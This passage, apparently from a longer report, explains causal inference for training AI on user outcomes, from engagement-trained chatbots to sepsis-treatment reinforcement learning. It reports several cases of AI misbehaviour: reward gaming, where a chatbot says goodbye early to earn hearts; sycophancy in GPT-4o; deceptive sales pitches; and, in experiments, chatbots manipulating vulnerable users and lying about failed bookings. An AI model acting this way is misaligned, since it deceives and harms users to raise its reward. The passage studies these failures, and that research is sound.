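If a coin flip decides which restaurants get a discount, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. For the comparison to be valid, the wholesaler must still follow the coin flip and record outcomes equally well in both groups. One restaurant's discount also must not affect the others' outcomes.

Participants can bias an experiment by choosing which tasks enter it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid 57 software developers to list tasks and then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more.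 METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

Language models sample their tokens at random, so once we account for everything the model saw, hidden facts about the user can't affect which answer it gave. A policy-gradient update from a model's own fresh rollouts is therefore free of confounding by those facts on average, even if each request gets only one answer. Hard requests add noise to the update but don't bias it against any particular answer. Confounding returns if people chose among the outputs, or if the records omit something the model used.

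Athey and colleagues use this randomness to measure how a feature of an answer affects the outcome. For each request, the system logs the answer it showed, another it could have shown, and the relative probability of the two. The analyst then looks only at requests where one answer had the feature and the other didn't.

Suppose a model drafts two messages to each restaurant and a coin flip decides which to send. If both drafts offer a discount, or neither does, the pair can't be used to measure the discount's effect. In 400 cases, only one draft offers a discount. Of the 200 restaurants that receive the discount draft, 120 stay, and of the 200 that receive the other, 110 stay. The estimated effect is 60% − 55% = 5 points, although with so few cases the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 points. Because each of these restaurants could have received either draft, the comparison is fair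 even if the model offers discounts mainly to restaurants in trouble.

The discount drafts may also be friendlier or longer, so the 5 points measure the effect of the whole draft, not just the discount. The result also applies only to restaurants for which the model could have written either draft. If the two drafts were not equally likely, the analyst has to use their probabilities to weight the outcomes. If nobody logged the probabilities, the analyst can estimate them by rerunning the same version of the model on the saved request.

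Conversations are harder to compare, because the user's earlier replies affect what the model writes next. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) warns that people who receive different messages may not be comparable even if their recorded histories match. Grouping conversations by topic or mood, for example, leaves out details that influenced the next message.

### Correcting existing records

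When randomising is impossible, the analyst can use adjustment, which means comparing similar cases and then averaging over the mix of cases, as in the calculation that gave 65% and 57.5%. Adjustment assumes that the records include every confounder and that each type of case sometimes received each option. If staff had used AI on every hard case, the records would contain no hard cases handled without it for comparison.

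Propensity weighting reaches the same answer by another route. The propensity is the probability that a case received the option it did, and each case counts as 1 divided by that probability. Staff used AI on 80% of hard cases and 20% of easy ones, so a hard case with AI counts 1.25 times and an easy one 5 times. The estimated success rate with AI is

(320 × 1.25 + 180 × 5) / 2,000 = 65%

A few cases can dominate the result, because an output with a 1% chance of appearing counts 100 times. The importance weights used on stale rollouts have the same problem.

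A doubly robust estimate combines these weights with a model that predicts outcomes. It starts with the average predicted outcome over all cases, then adds a correction. To calculate the correction, take each case that received the option, subtract the predicted outcome from the actual one, and multiply by the case's weight. The correction is the sum of these results divided by the number of all cases. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a 50% success rate with AI for every case. Among the cases that used AI, the hard ones yield 80 fewer successes than predicted, or −100 after weighting, and the easy ones yield 80 more, or +400 after weighting. The correction is 300 / 2,000, or 15 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 50% to the correct 65%.

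The estimate is also right when the weights are wrong but the predictions are correct. If the model predicts 40% for hard cases and 90% for easy ones, the prediction errors within each group add up to zero, so the estimate stays at 65% whatever weight each group gets. The method fails when both the weights and the predictions are wrong. If the records omit difficulty, every case gets the same weight and the same 50% prediction, and the estimate is the misleading 50%.

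*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applied such methods to the records of a health coach based on a language model. Seven students had rated 280 of its responses. The paper estimated how the coach would have scored, on a combined measure of ratings and technical success, if it had always used a tool, such as web search or code, or never used one. The estimates were 0.304 for always using tools and 0.044 for never using them.

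That ranking depends on how the score weighs its parts. Without the weights, always using tools did slightly worse on both user satisfaction and the technical measure. It was estimated to do much worse on both for users with low health literacy and high confidence. But the seven people were divided into four types, with fewer than two per type on average, so the subgroup results are little more than anecdotes. The system also hadn't logged the probabilities of its choices, and the researchers' estimates of how likely it was to use each tool were off by about 16 percentage points on average.

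Jin and Syrgkanis combine a large set of confounded records with a small experiment that assigns models to users at random. The experiment shows how people rate an output when they did not choose the model, and rerunning each model on saved requests shows what it would have produced. The experiment and the reruns are enough to compare the models, and the confounded records only reduce random error. The method assumes that the reruns match the deployed models and that users' hidden traits affect an output only through the request. The second assumption generally fails when a conversation continues over several rounds.

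A test of the idea used real summaries of 48 news articles, with grades from a language model and simulated user choices. With 20 randomised ratings and 2,000 confounded ones, choosing models using only the randomised ratings scored 0.0170 points per article below the best choice, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using only the confounded ratings reduced the gap to 0.0128. With 200 randomised ratings, using those alone was slightly better, with a gap of 0.0121. A large biased sample can therefore be more useful than a tiny unbiased one, though this depends on how strong the bias is.

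In the same test, the doubly robust correction reduced the typical error in a model's estimated value from 0.048 to 0.039 for the method based on confounded records, but raised it from 0.084 to 0.161 for the method based only on the experiment. The increase probably happened because the correction relied on a small number of noisy ratings.

Some providers don't reveal the probabilities of their models' outputs. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) evaluates a new model without them, by matching its outputs to human-rated outputs with similar meanings from an older model. This seems reasonable for ratings of quality, but it is riskier for an outcome like customer retention, because two nearly identical messages could offer discounts of 5% and 15%.

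### When people can ignore the advice

A company can randomise who receives advice, but usually not who follows it. In an encouragement design, the company randomises the offer of advice and then estimates the effect of using it. Alibaba did this for four weeks in early 2024, giving 2,895 customer-service agents access to an AI assistant and leaving 3,045 others without it. The assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution, which agents could send, edit or ignore.

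Access raised customer ratings by an average of 0.042 points on a five-point scale. This is the effect of offering the assistant, including to agents who ignored it. Agents with access used its suggestions in 21.5% of chats. If access matters only through use, then

effect of use = effect of access / increase in use ≈ 0.042 / 0.215 ≈ 0.20

Ni and colleagues' fuller calculation, which uses each agent's daily rate of use, gives 0.184. Neither access nor use had a detectable effect on whether customers returned with the same problem within three days.

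The division is valid only if access changes nothing for agents who don't use the suggestions. An agent who read a suggestion and typed the same idea in different words would violate this assumption, because the study would count the chat as one without AI. Ni and colleagues found no significant effects among agents who had access but never used the assistant, which is reassuring but doesn't cover agents who used it occasionally. The method also assumes that access doesn't make anyone less likely to use the assistant, which is safe here because agents without access couldn't use it at all.

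The estimate applies only to agents who used the assistant because they had access, and it is an average that can hide large differences between agents. Access raised the ratings of the weakest fifth of agents by 0.81 points and lowered those of the strongest fifth by 0.28. An adviser trained on the average effect would learn to help both groups in the same way.

### When one user's outcome depends on another's advice

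All these methods normally assume that advice to one person doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. When it does, this is called interference. Suppose a model gives marketing advice to 50 of the 100 restaurants in a town, and each gains 10 diners a night, all taken from the other 50. Because the other restaurants lose 10 diners each, comparing the two groups gives an apparent benefit of 20 diners a night per restaurant. Giving the advice to all 100 would achieve nothing. A model rewarded on this comparison would learn to give advice that shifts diners between restaurants without increasing the total.

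The usual remedy is to randomise whole groups that have little contact with each other, such as towns. But this makes the sample much smaller, because 100 restaurants in one town then count as roughly one case.

Interference can also occur within one person's work. Alibaba's agents handled about 2.7 chats at once, and using the assistant seems to have increased the time the strongest agents spent away from each chat. If Alibaba had randomised individual chats, an assisted chat could have slowed down an unassisted one that the same agent was handling, which would have made the assistant look better than it was. Alibaba randomised agents instead, so each agent's simultaneous chats were in the same group.

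### When a forecast changes its own outcome

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when the bank can use its records to separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the borrower's circumstances. They prove that the bank cannot do this without further assumptions if it always makes the same forecast for borrowers in the same circumstances.

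Suppose a borrower's losses are 2x + 3f, where x is the borrower's debt and f is the bank's forecast. If the forecast equals x, the recorded losses are 5x. The records would look the same if the forecast had no effect and debt alone caused losses of 5x.

Randomly varying the forecasts makes it possible to measure their effect on the outcome, provided that every forecast a future model might make had some chance of appearing in the records. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that lenders can't readily randomise, because regulation limits how they set interest rates. Their second solution requires the forecast to depend on the inputs in a more complicated way than the outcome directly does. Suppose the forecast is x + x², where x is debt, and losses are 5x + 3x². If the direct effect of debt is linear, the x² term in the losses must come from the forecast, so its coefficient, 3, measures the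 forecast's effect.

The third solution uses forecasts that come in categories, such as high and low risk. Borrowers just above and just below the threshold between categories are almost identical, so a sudden jump in losses there must come from the forecast. Applying the result to borrowers far from the threshold requires assuming that the forecast affects everyone equally.

In tests on census data with simulated outcomes, a small amount of random noise in the forecasts was enough to make it possible to predict what would happen under a new model. When none of the three conditions held, using the recorded forecasts gave worse predictions than ignoring them. The positive results also depend on having saved forecasts, which few public datasets include.

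A forecast can be accurate and still lead to bad decisions. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) cites Swiss records in which jobseekers at high risk of long-term unemployment were less likely to get places on the most effective training courses, although they stood to benefit most. A model trained on those outcomes would predict poor prospects for these jobseekers, and the prediction would come true if caseworkers then gave the places to others. The paper recommends forecasting what would happen to each person with the training and without it. Each person's outcome can be used to score only one of those two forecasts, and if caseworkers choose who gets the training, their choices can confound the scores.

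## What happens when clicks, reactions and sales are the reward?

Large online platforms can avoid some of these problems because they can randomly assign users to different versions of a model and observe millions of responses within days. The data cost almost nothing to collect, since people click, react and buy anyway. Behaviour may also reveal preferences that paid raters miss. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that raters who follow a company's guidelines may not want what ordinary users want.

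### Clicks on advertisements

Meta offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their ad text. The advertiser types a first version, a language model suggests others, and the advertiser chooses up to five to run. The tool's original model learned to imitate sample ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a successor, AdLlama, on click rate, the share of an ad's views that lead to a click.

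Meta had records of ads that advertisers had run in several wordings, with the same picture and target audience. The researchers paired wordings of the same ad and marked the one with the higher click rate as better. They used about 7 million of these pairs to train a reward model, a network that scores any ad text. AdLlama then wrote new texts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring texts more likely. Facebook users saw none of these texts during training, so this was archived training, with predicted clicks as the reward.

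Comparing wordings of the same ad removes confounders such as the picture. It may not remove all of them, because Meta's system adjusts which wording it shows as an ad runs, so two wordings may have reached different people. The reward model was also weak, picking the better wording in about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Advertisers mostly care about purchases, but Jiang and colleagues chose the click rate as a proxy because purchases are so rare that the purchase rate is much noisier. Under the sample-size rule of thumb, detecting a 6.7% improvement on a click rate of 3.1% takes about 110,000 views of each wording. If one click in 20 led to a purchase, detecting the same relative improvement in the purchase rate would take about 2.3 million views of each.

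From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an imitation model. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click rate of about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for the others, a relative gain of 6.7% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 13%). They also created 18.5% more versions of their ads. Meta's system favours versions that do well, so part of the gain may come from having more versions to choose from. Jiang and colleagues call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but the trial measured clicks rather than sales.

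### Hearts for a chatbot

Han and colleagues, also at Meta, trained a chatbot to earn the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Users do this for about one reply in 1,000. The researchers chose this signal partly because it correlates with retention. New users whose share of replies with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation may not be causal, since people who like the chatbot may both give hearts and come back.

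The researchers trained a model on a million replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Its predictions were useful even without reinforcement learning. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, the average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

They then added the prediction to a reward that already included helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts each.

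| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the chatbot's tone became more cheerful.

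Users often give a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" had received hearts twice as often as the average reply. Because of this confounder, the chatbot learned to say goodbye before users had finished talking. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

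The trial counted hearts per reply, so shorter conversations can raise the rate even if users are no happier. One heart in a conversation of ten replies gives a rate of 10%. If the chatbot ends the same conversation after eight replies and the user still gives one heart, the rate is 12.5%.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Meta also lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved the underlying model over 15 versions. In each cycle, Meta collected conversations, trained reward models on them, trained a new chatbot and compared it with the current one on real users for seven days. The tests measured how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much users engaged with them (depth). Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public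 launch increased engagement. The fourteenth version, for example, raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

Most of the reward came from people paid to compare replies and choose the more engaging one. Meta also trained models to predict user behaviour, such as whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. It did not use these predictions directly in reinforcement learning because a chatbot could easily exploit them. For example, users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even if it leads to a better answer. They also tend to give one at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is saying something flattering. Meta used two of the predictions only to help choose which of several candidate replies the chatbot should learn to imitate.

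The twelfth version shows that a reward model can badly mispredict how real users will respond. A reward model trained on user conversations scored this version's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. A reward model trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Meta then adopted a rule that the win rate from the model trained on user conversations should stay below 65%, and the next three versions increased engagement again. The rule may have helped, but Meta also changed its training data and its instructions to raters.

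These reward models went out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 matched the raters' choices on 61% of live-chat comparisons from that batch, but on only 50% of those from November, which is no better than chance. Fresher prompts also helped in a live test, where training on prompts from the latest chatbot's conversations gave 10.6% more depth than training on older ones.

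### Three ways a good score can be bad for the user

Suppose a produce wholesaler rewards a model for every crate the model sells. The model might persuade a chef to order more lettuce than the restaurant can use. Sales would go up but the restaurant would lose money, so higher sales don't always mean the customer is better off.

If the chef notices the waste after a month and changes supplier, the metric was also too short-term. Rewarding the model for sales over 90 days would have penalised the bad advice.

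The model might instead convince the chef that a good restaurant always keeps a full cold store. The chef would then continue to order too much and be happy with the service, so waiting longer would not expose the problem. The model would have changed the person whose behaviour determines its reward.

### When the metric is not the user's interest

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what models learn when they compete for an audience. A model wrote two sales pitches for each of 1,024 real products, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. Training then made the more popular pitch more likely. El and Zou did the same with campaign statements competing for votes and social-media posts competing for attention. Another version of the training also taught the model to predict the audience's reasons.

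They trained two open models, Qwen and Llama, each with 8 billion weights, and had GPT-4o judge whether the models' outputs were harmful. The table shows the percentage of harmful outputs before and after the training that included the audience's reasons.

| Harm | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
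| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social-media posts, which became more accurate. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The added deception did not always improve results. After training, Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often but beat its original pitches only 50.5% of the time.

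El and Zou also showed Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This suggests that training against simulated customers can make text more persuasive to real ones, but it doesn't show that the deception persuaded them.

OpenAI saw a related problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it gave answers likely to please users even when those answers were bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

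The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not measure how much of the problem came from the ratings.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. But the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please people. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

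### When the metric is too short-term

OpenAI said in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is difficult because a user who returns next month may have had hundreds of conversations in between, any of which could have affected their satisfaction.

Pinterest, a site where people browse and save images, has tried to find early behaviour that predicts whether users will return. Its system recommends images rather than writing text, but faces the same problem. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had barely used the site for two weeks. About 4% then became regular users for at least the next two weeks.

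At first, more clicking seemed to predict that someone would become a regular user, but the relationship reversed once the researchers accounted for how many images people had seen. Saving images and exploring related ones predicted regular use both before and after this adjustment.

Pinterest therefore rewarded its system for recommendations that led to saves, downloads or screenshots later in the same session. In live tests lasting three to four weeks, rewarding downloads and screenshots increased sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36%. Weekly users rose by about 0.1% in the tests of these rewards. These gains are small, but they show that a better-chosen early reward can also improve a slower outcome.

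Pinterest also penalised recommendations that people opened and closed within a second. The overall results looked good at first, but longer measurement showed that retention was getting worse among less active users. They often needed less time to decide whether an image interested them, so Pinterest reduced their threshold to half a second. In a month-long test of the new version, the trends in daily and weekly use were positive for both less active and more active users.

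Even a perfect measure of retention would fix only the problem of measuring too early, because people can return every day to a product that does them no good.

### When the model changes the user

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot can earn better ratings by changing what users do. In one experiment, simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the chatbot's later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, and many more users went ahead. The researchers acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, but it shows how a model can raise its reward by influencing a person's choice.

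Another experiment used conversations resembling therapy. Some simulated users wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or become violent, and gave a thumbs-up when they got it. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Even a small group of vulnerable users can affect which behavior is rewarded. Suppose harmful encouragement raises the approval rate from 30% to 90% among the 2% of users who are vulnerable, but lowers it from 80% to 10% among the rest. Encouraging everyone would reduce the average approval rate by 67 points. Encouraging only the vulnerable users would raise it by 1.2 points, so a model that can tell the groups apart gets more reward by treating them differently.

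The vulnerable users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to recognise, but the effect persisted when Williams and colleagues removed this clue. All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote them so that harmful answers would earn approval. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn to find and exploit such users, but not how common such users are. Training over as many as ten steps of conversation was too unstable to produce much more harm than training over one or two.

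### Which safeguards worked

The simplest safeguard is to limit how strongly training optimizes for the reward. When Han and colleagues put a lower weight on hearts, their chatbot did not say goodbye repeatedly and lost less helpfulness, but its gain in hearts was only about a third as large, and the share of its replies containing "bye" still nearly tripled. AdLlama's text became repetitive or irrelevant when training went on too long, even as its scores kept rising. The researchers used a small number of human judgements and a second reward model, trained on different data, to choose an earlier version of the model. The live test suggests this worked well enough for ads.

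A model may keep an unwanted feature even after developers remove it from the reward. Nie and colleagues tried to reduce emojis in Meta's social chatbot by hiding them from the reward model. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. They now clean the training prompts as well.

Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy conversations. They did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could make a harmful model look safe.

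Filtering was somewhat more effective. Another language model removed conversations it considered harmful from the training data, which reduced harmful behaviour in several experiments. However, it also led a travel-booking assistant to adopt a new tactic. Without the filter, the assistant had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. Adding the filter stopped this lying, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. The filter often missed this subtler tactic.

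Standard tests may miss the damage too. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests did not include the kind of user it had learned to target. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting conversations from the training data, which outside evaluators usually can't see.

Within a week of withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release, invite some users to try new versions early, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user ratings were good. It was too soon to know whether these changes would work.

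## Can patient outcomes train medical AI?

A patient's recovery matters more than a user's click, but it takes longer to observe and is often missing from records. Researchers who use death as an outcome usually count deaths within a fixed period, such as 90 days. *Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a period of 30 days for readmission to hospital and two years for readmission to intensive care. Symptoms can be quicker to measure. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, phones patients after eight days to ask whether they feel better.

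In one set of intensive-care records from Boston, 11.3% of patients with sepsis died in hospital and 18.9% had died by day 90, so a hospital that stopped counting at discharge would have missed about 40% of the deaths by day 90. In the first hospital's records, a patient who is readmitted elsewhere looks like one who stayed well. In one study, Penda's calls went unanswered for about 61% of visits. Many cancer patients are still alive when their records end, so trainers know only that they survived at least that long.

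### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat it partly with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes an attempt to learn the best doses from patients' survival. The system, called the AI Clinician, is the best-known attempt to learn treatment from an outcome reward, though it is not a language model.

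They used the Boston records, which covered 17,083 admissions, and set aside a fifth of them for testing. They split each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, described each block with 48 measurements, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the blocks into 750 states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions. They counted how often each action in each state led to each other state. They assigned a reward of +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

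An algorithm used these counts to calculate the value of every action. Suppose a dose leads half the time to a state with 90% survival and half the time to one with 50% survival. Overall survival is 70%, so the dose has a value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40, ignoring a small discount for delay. Without ever treating a patient, the algorithm repeatedly switched each state to its most valuable action until nothing changed. As a precaution, the researchers excluded transitions they had seen fewer than five times.

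The AI Clinician had an estimated value of 84.5 on records of 79,073 admissions to other hospitals, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. These records didn't include 90-day survival, so the test used deaths in hospital. A value of 84.5 implies that at most 8% of patients would have died, about half the 16.4% who did. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors used them 17% of the time. Death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors gave doses close to its recommendations.

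### Why the estimates were hard to trust

A few months earlier, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), which Komorowski co-authored, had described how such results can mislead. Similar policies trained for the paper tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat almost all of these patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the treatment looks bad. The records contain hardly any equally sick patients who went untreated, whose outcomes would show that doing nothing is worse. The same confounding made a helpful AI assistant look harmful in the customer-service example.

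Confounding also weakens the finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment. Both appeared to work because patients who needed little treatment were the least likely to die, and most of the recommended doses were small on the scale of the graph.

To estimate how a new policy would perform, researchers usually give more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. If the policy allows only one dose in each state, a patient counts only if the doctor's choice matched the policy in every block. If the chance of a match is 70% in each of 13 blocks, only about 1% of patients count. In tests by Gottesman and colleagues, an average of only 25 of 3,855 patients matched the learned policy throughout, and their stays were unusually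 short. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. Komorowski and colleagues kept every patient in the calculation by assuming the AI Clinician would choose a different dose 1% of the time, but patients whose doctors often disagreed with it still counted for very little.

The learned policies were unstable too. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first policy on only 26% of treatment choices.

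Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed to a warning sign in the original results, where a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. They argued that the evaluation leaves out the hard cases, because a death despite good care counts against the doctors but counts for almost nothing against a policy that would have done something different. Their own version of the system recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. They wanted the reward to include short-term goals such as restoring blood pressure.

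The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and a small fraction of the patients. They said the no-drug policy scored well because the method evaluates it only on the healthiest patients. The AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave, so it was not simply avoiding treatment. The developers had chosen 90-day survival because treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output can worsen survival, much as the heart drugs in CAST suppressed extra beats but increased deaths. They also called the system "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

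The reply is a good answer to the criticism that the AI Clinician avoids treatment. But if the method can rank a plainly bad policy above the doctors' decisions, a score of 84.5 is weak evidence that the AI Clinician would save lives.

A later paper, *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023), added factors that contribute to death and indicators from treatment guidelines to the reward. It also proposed another way to evaluate policies from records. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* studied how the AI Clinician's suggestions affect doctors' prescribing in 24 patient scenarios. Neither paper shows what happens to patients who receive the recommended doses.

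### How an accurate prediction can harm patients

A model that predicts outcomes without recommending treatment can still harm patients, because doctors act on its predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, the hospital starts reserving it for the patients a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit.

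The table adds invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind. Before the hospital used the model, everyone received radiotherapy.

| Tumour | Forecast of six-month survival | Survival before | Survival after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% (still treated) |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% (no longer treated) |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's average Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.22. The chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half, rises from 60% to 71%. A calibration check would reveal a problem, because only 20% of the patients with a 40% forecast survive. But if the trainers update the model on the new outcomes, it will learn to forecast 20% for them. The Brier score then improves to 0.20, the calibration error disappears, and the lower forecast gives the hospital even more reason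 to withhold treatment.

A model that helps patients can look less accurate as a result. If doctors give preventive drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients have one, and the forecasts look worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed outcomes, and is therefore useless for choosing treatments. Their proofs cover a simple case in which patients differ in one yes-or-no characteristic and doctors previously treated everyone or no one. In their simulations, harmful self-fulfilling predictions also arose with ordinary treatment effects.

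### Training on health records

Xiao and colleagues used outcome rewards to train a small model with 9 million weights that reads coded medical events instead of words. The model simulates what happens to a patient after discharge, one event at a time. Each simulation earns 1 if it matches the real record on whether the patient returned to hospital within 30 days, and 0 otherwise. The forecast is the share of simulations in which the patient returns.

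One pass through the training data reduced calibration error from 0.082 to between 0.033 and 0.039, depending on the algorithm, even though this reward, like others for picking the right side, could encourage overconfidence. With the better algorithm, the model's chance of ranking a readmitted patient above one who was not readmitted rose from 73.9% to 75.2%. A standard classifier trained on the same outcomes reached 74.9%, so most of this gain did not require reinforcement learning. Gemini-3.7-Flash, a general-purpose model without this training, reached 66.7%.

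Xiao and colleagues dropped training cases whose records ended before the 30 days were up, unless the patient had already been readmitted. This overrepresents readmissions, just as training only on questions that resolve early overrepresents yes answers. They then balanced the two outcomes, which removed the excess but could not restore the dropped patients.

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, trained a language model called HCC-STAR on about 28,000 liver-cancer cases from an American registry. Because the registry holds only basic facts, such as tumour size and survival in months, they had language models expand each entry into a realistic medical note. One part of the reward scored the model's survival estimates, and another scored its treatment rankings against lists consistent with medical guidelines. Patient outcomes therefore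 trained the model to predict survival, while its treatment advice was mostly based on existing guidelines.

In records from 12 Chinese hospitals, the estimated median survival was 51 months for patients whose treatment followed the model's recommendations, compared with 29 and 32 months under two sets of guidelines. The paper describes this analysis as hypothetical, and it has the same weakness as the AI Clinician's analysis of matched doses, because patients who were fit enough for the recommended treatment may have lived longer anyway. The survival analysis also excluded patients who died around the time of surgery, which would make any model that recommends surgery too often look better than it is.

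Other projects use GRPO in similar ways. *OncoReason* (2025) applies it to predicting cancer survival, and *EHR-R1* (2025) to analysing health records, with a reward for accurate answers. In *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026), an agent learns to request information about a patient before choosing a treatment. Training raised one model's average score in that environment from about zero to 0.53, but the score doesn't measure whether patients live longer.

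### Fewer errors, but healthier patients?

Penda Health and OpenAI tested AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes, during real consultations. The tool shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can still ignore the advice. Penda adapted GPT-4o with written instructions and did not train it on outcomes.

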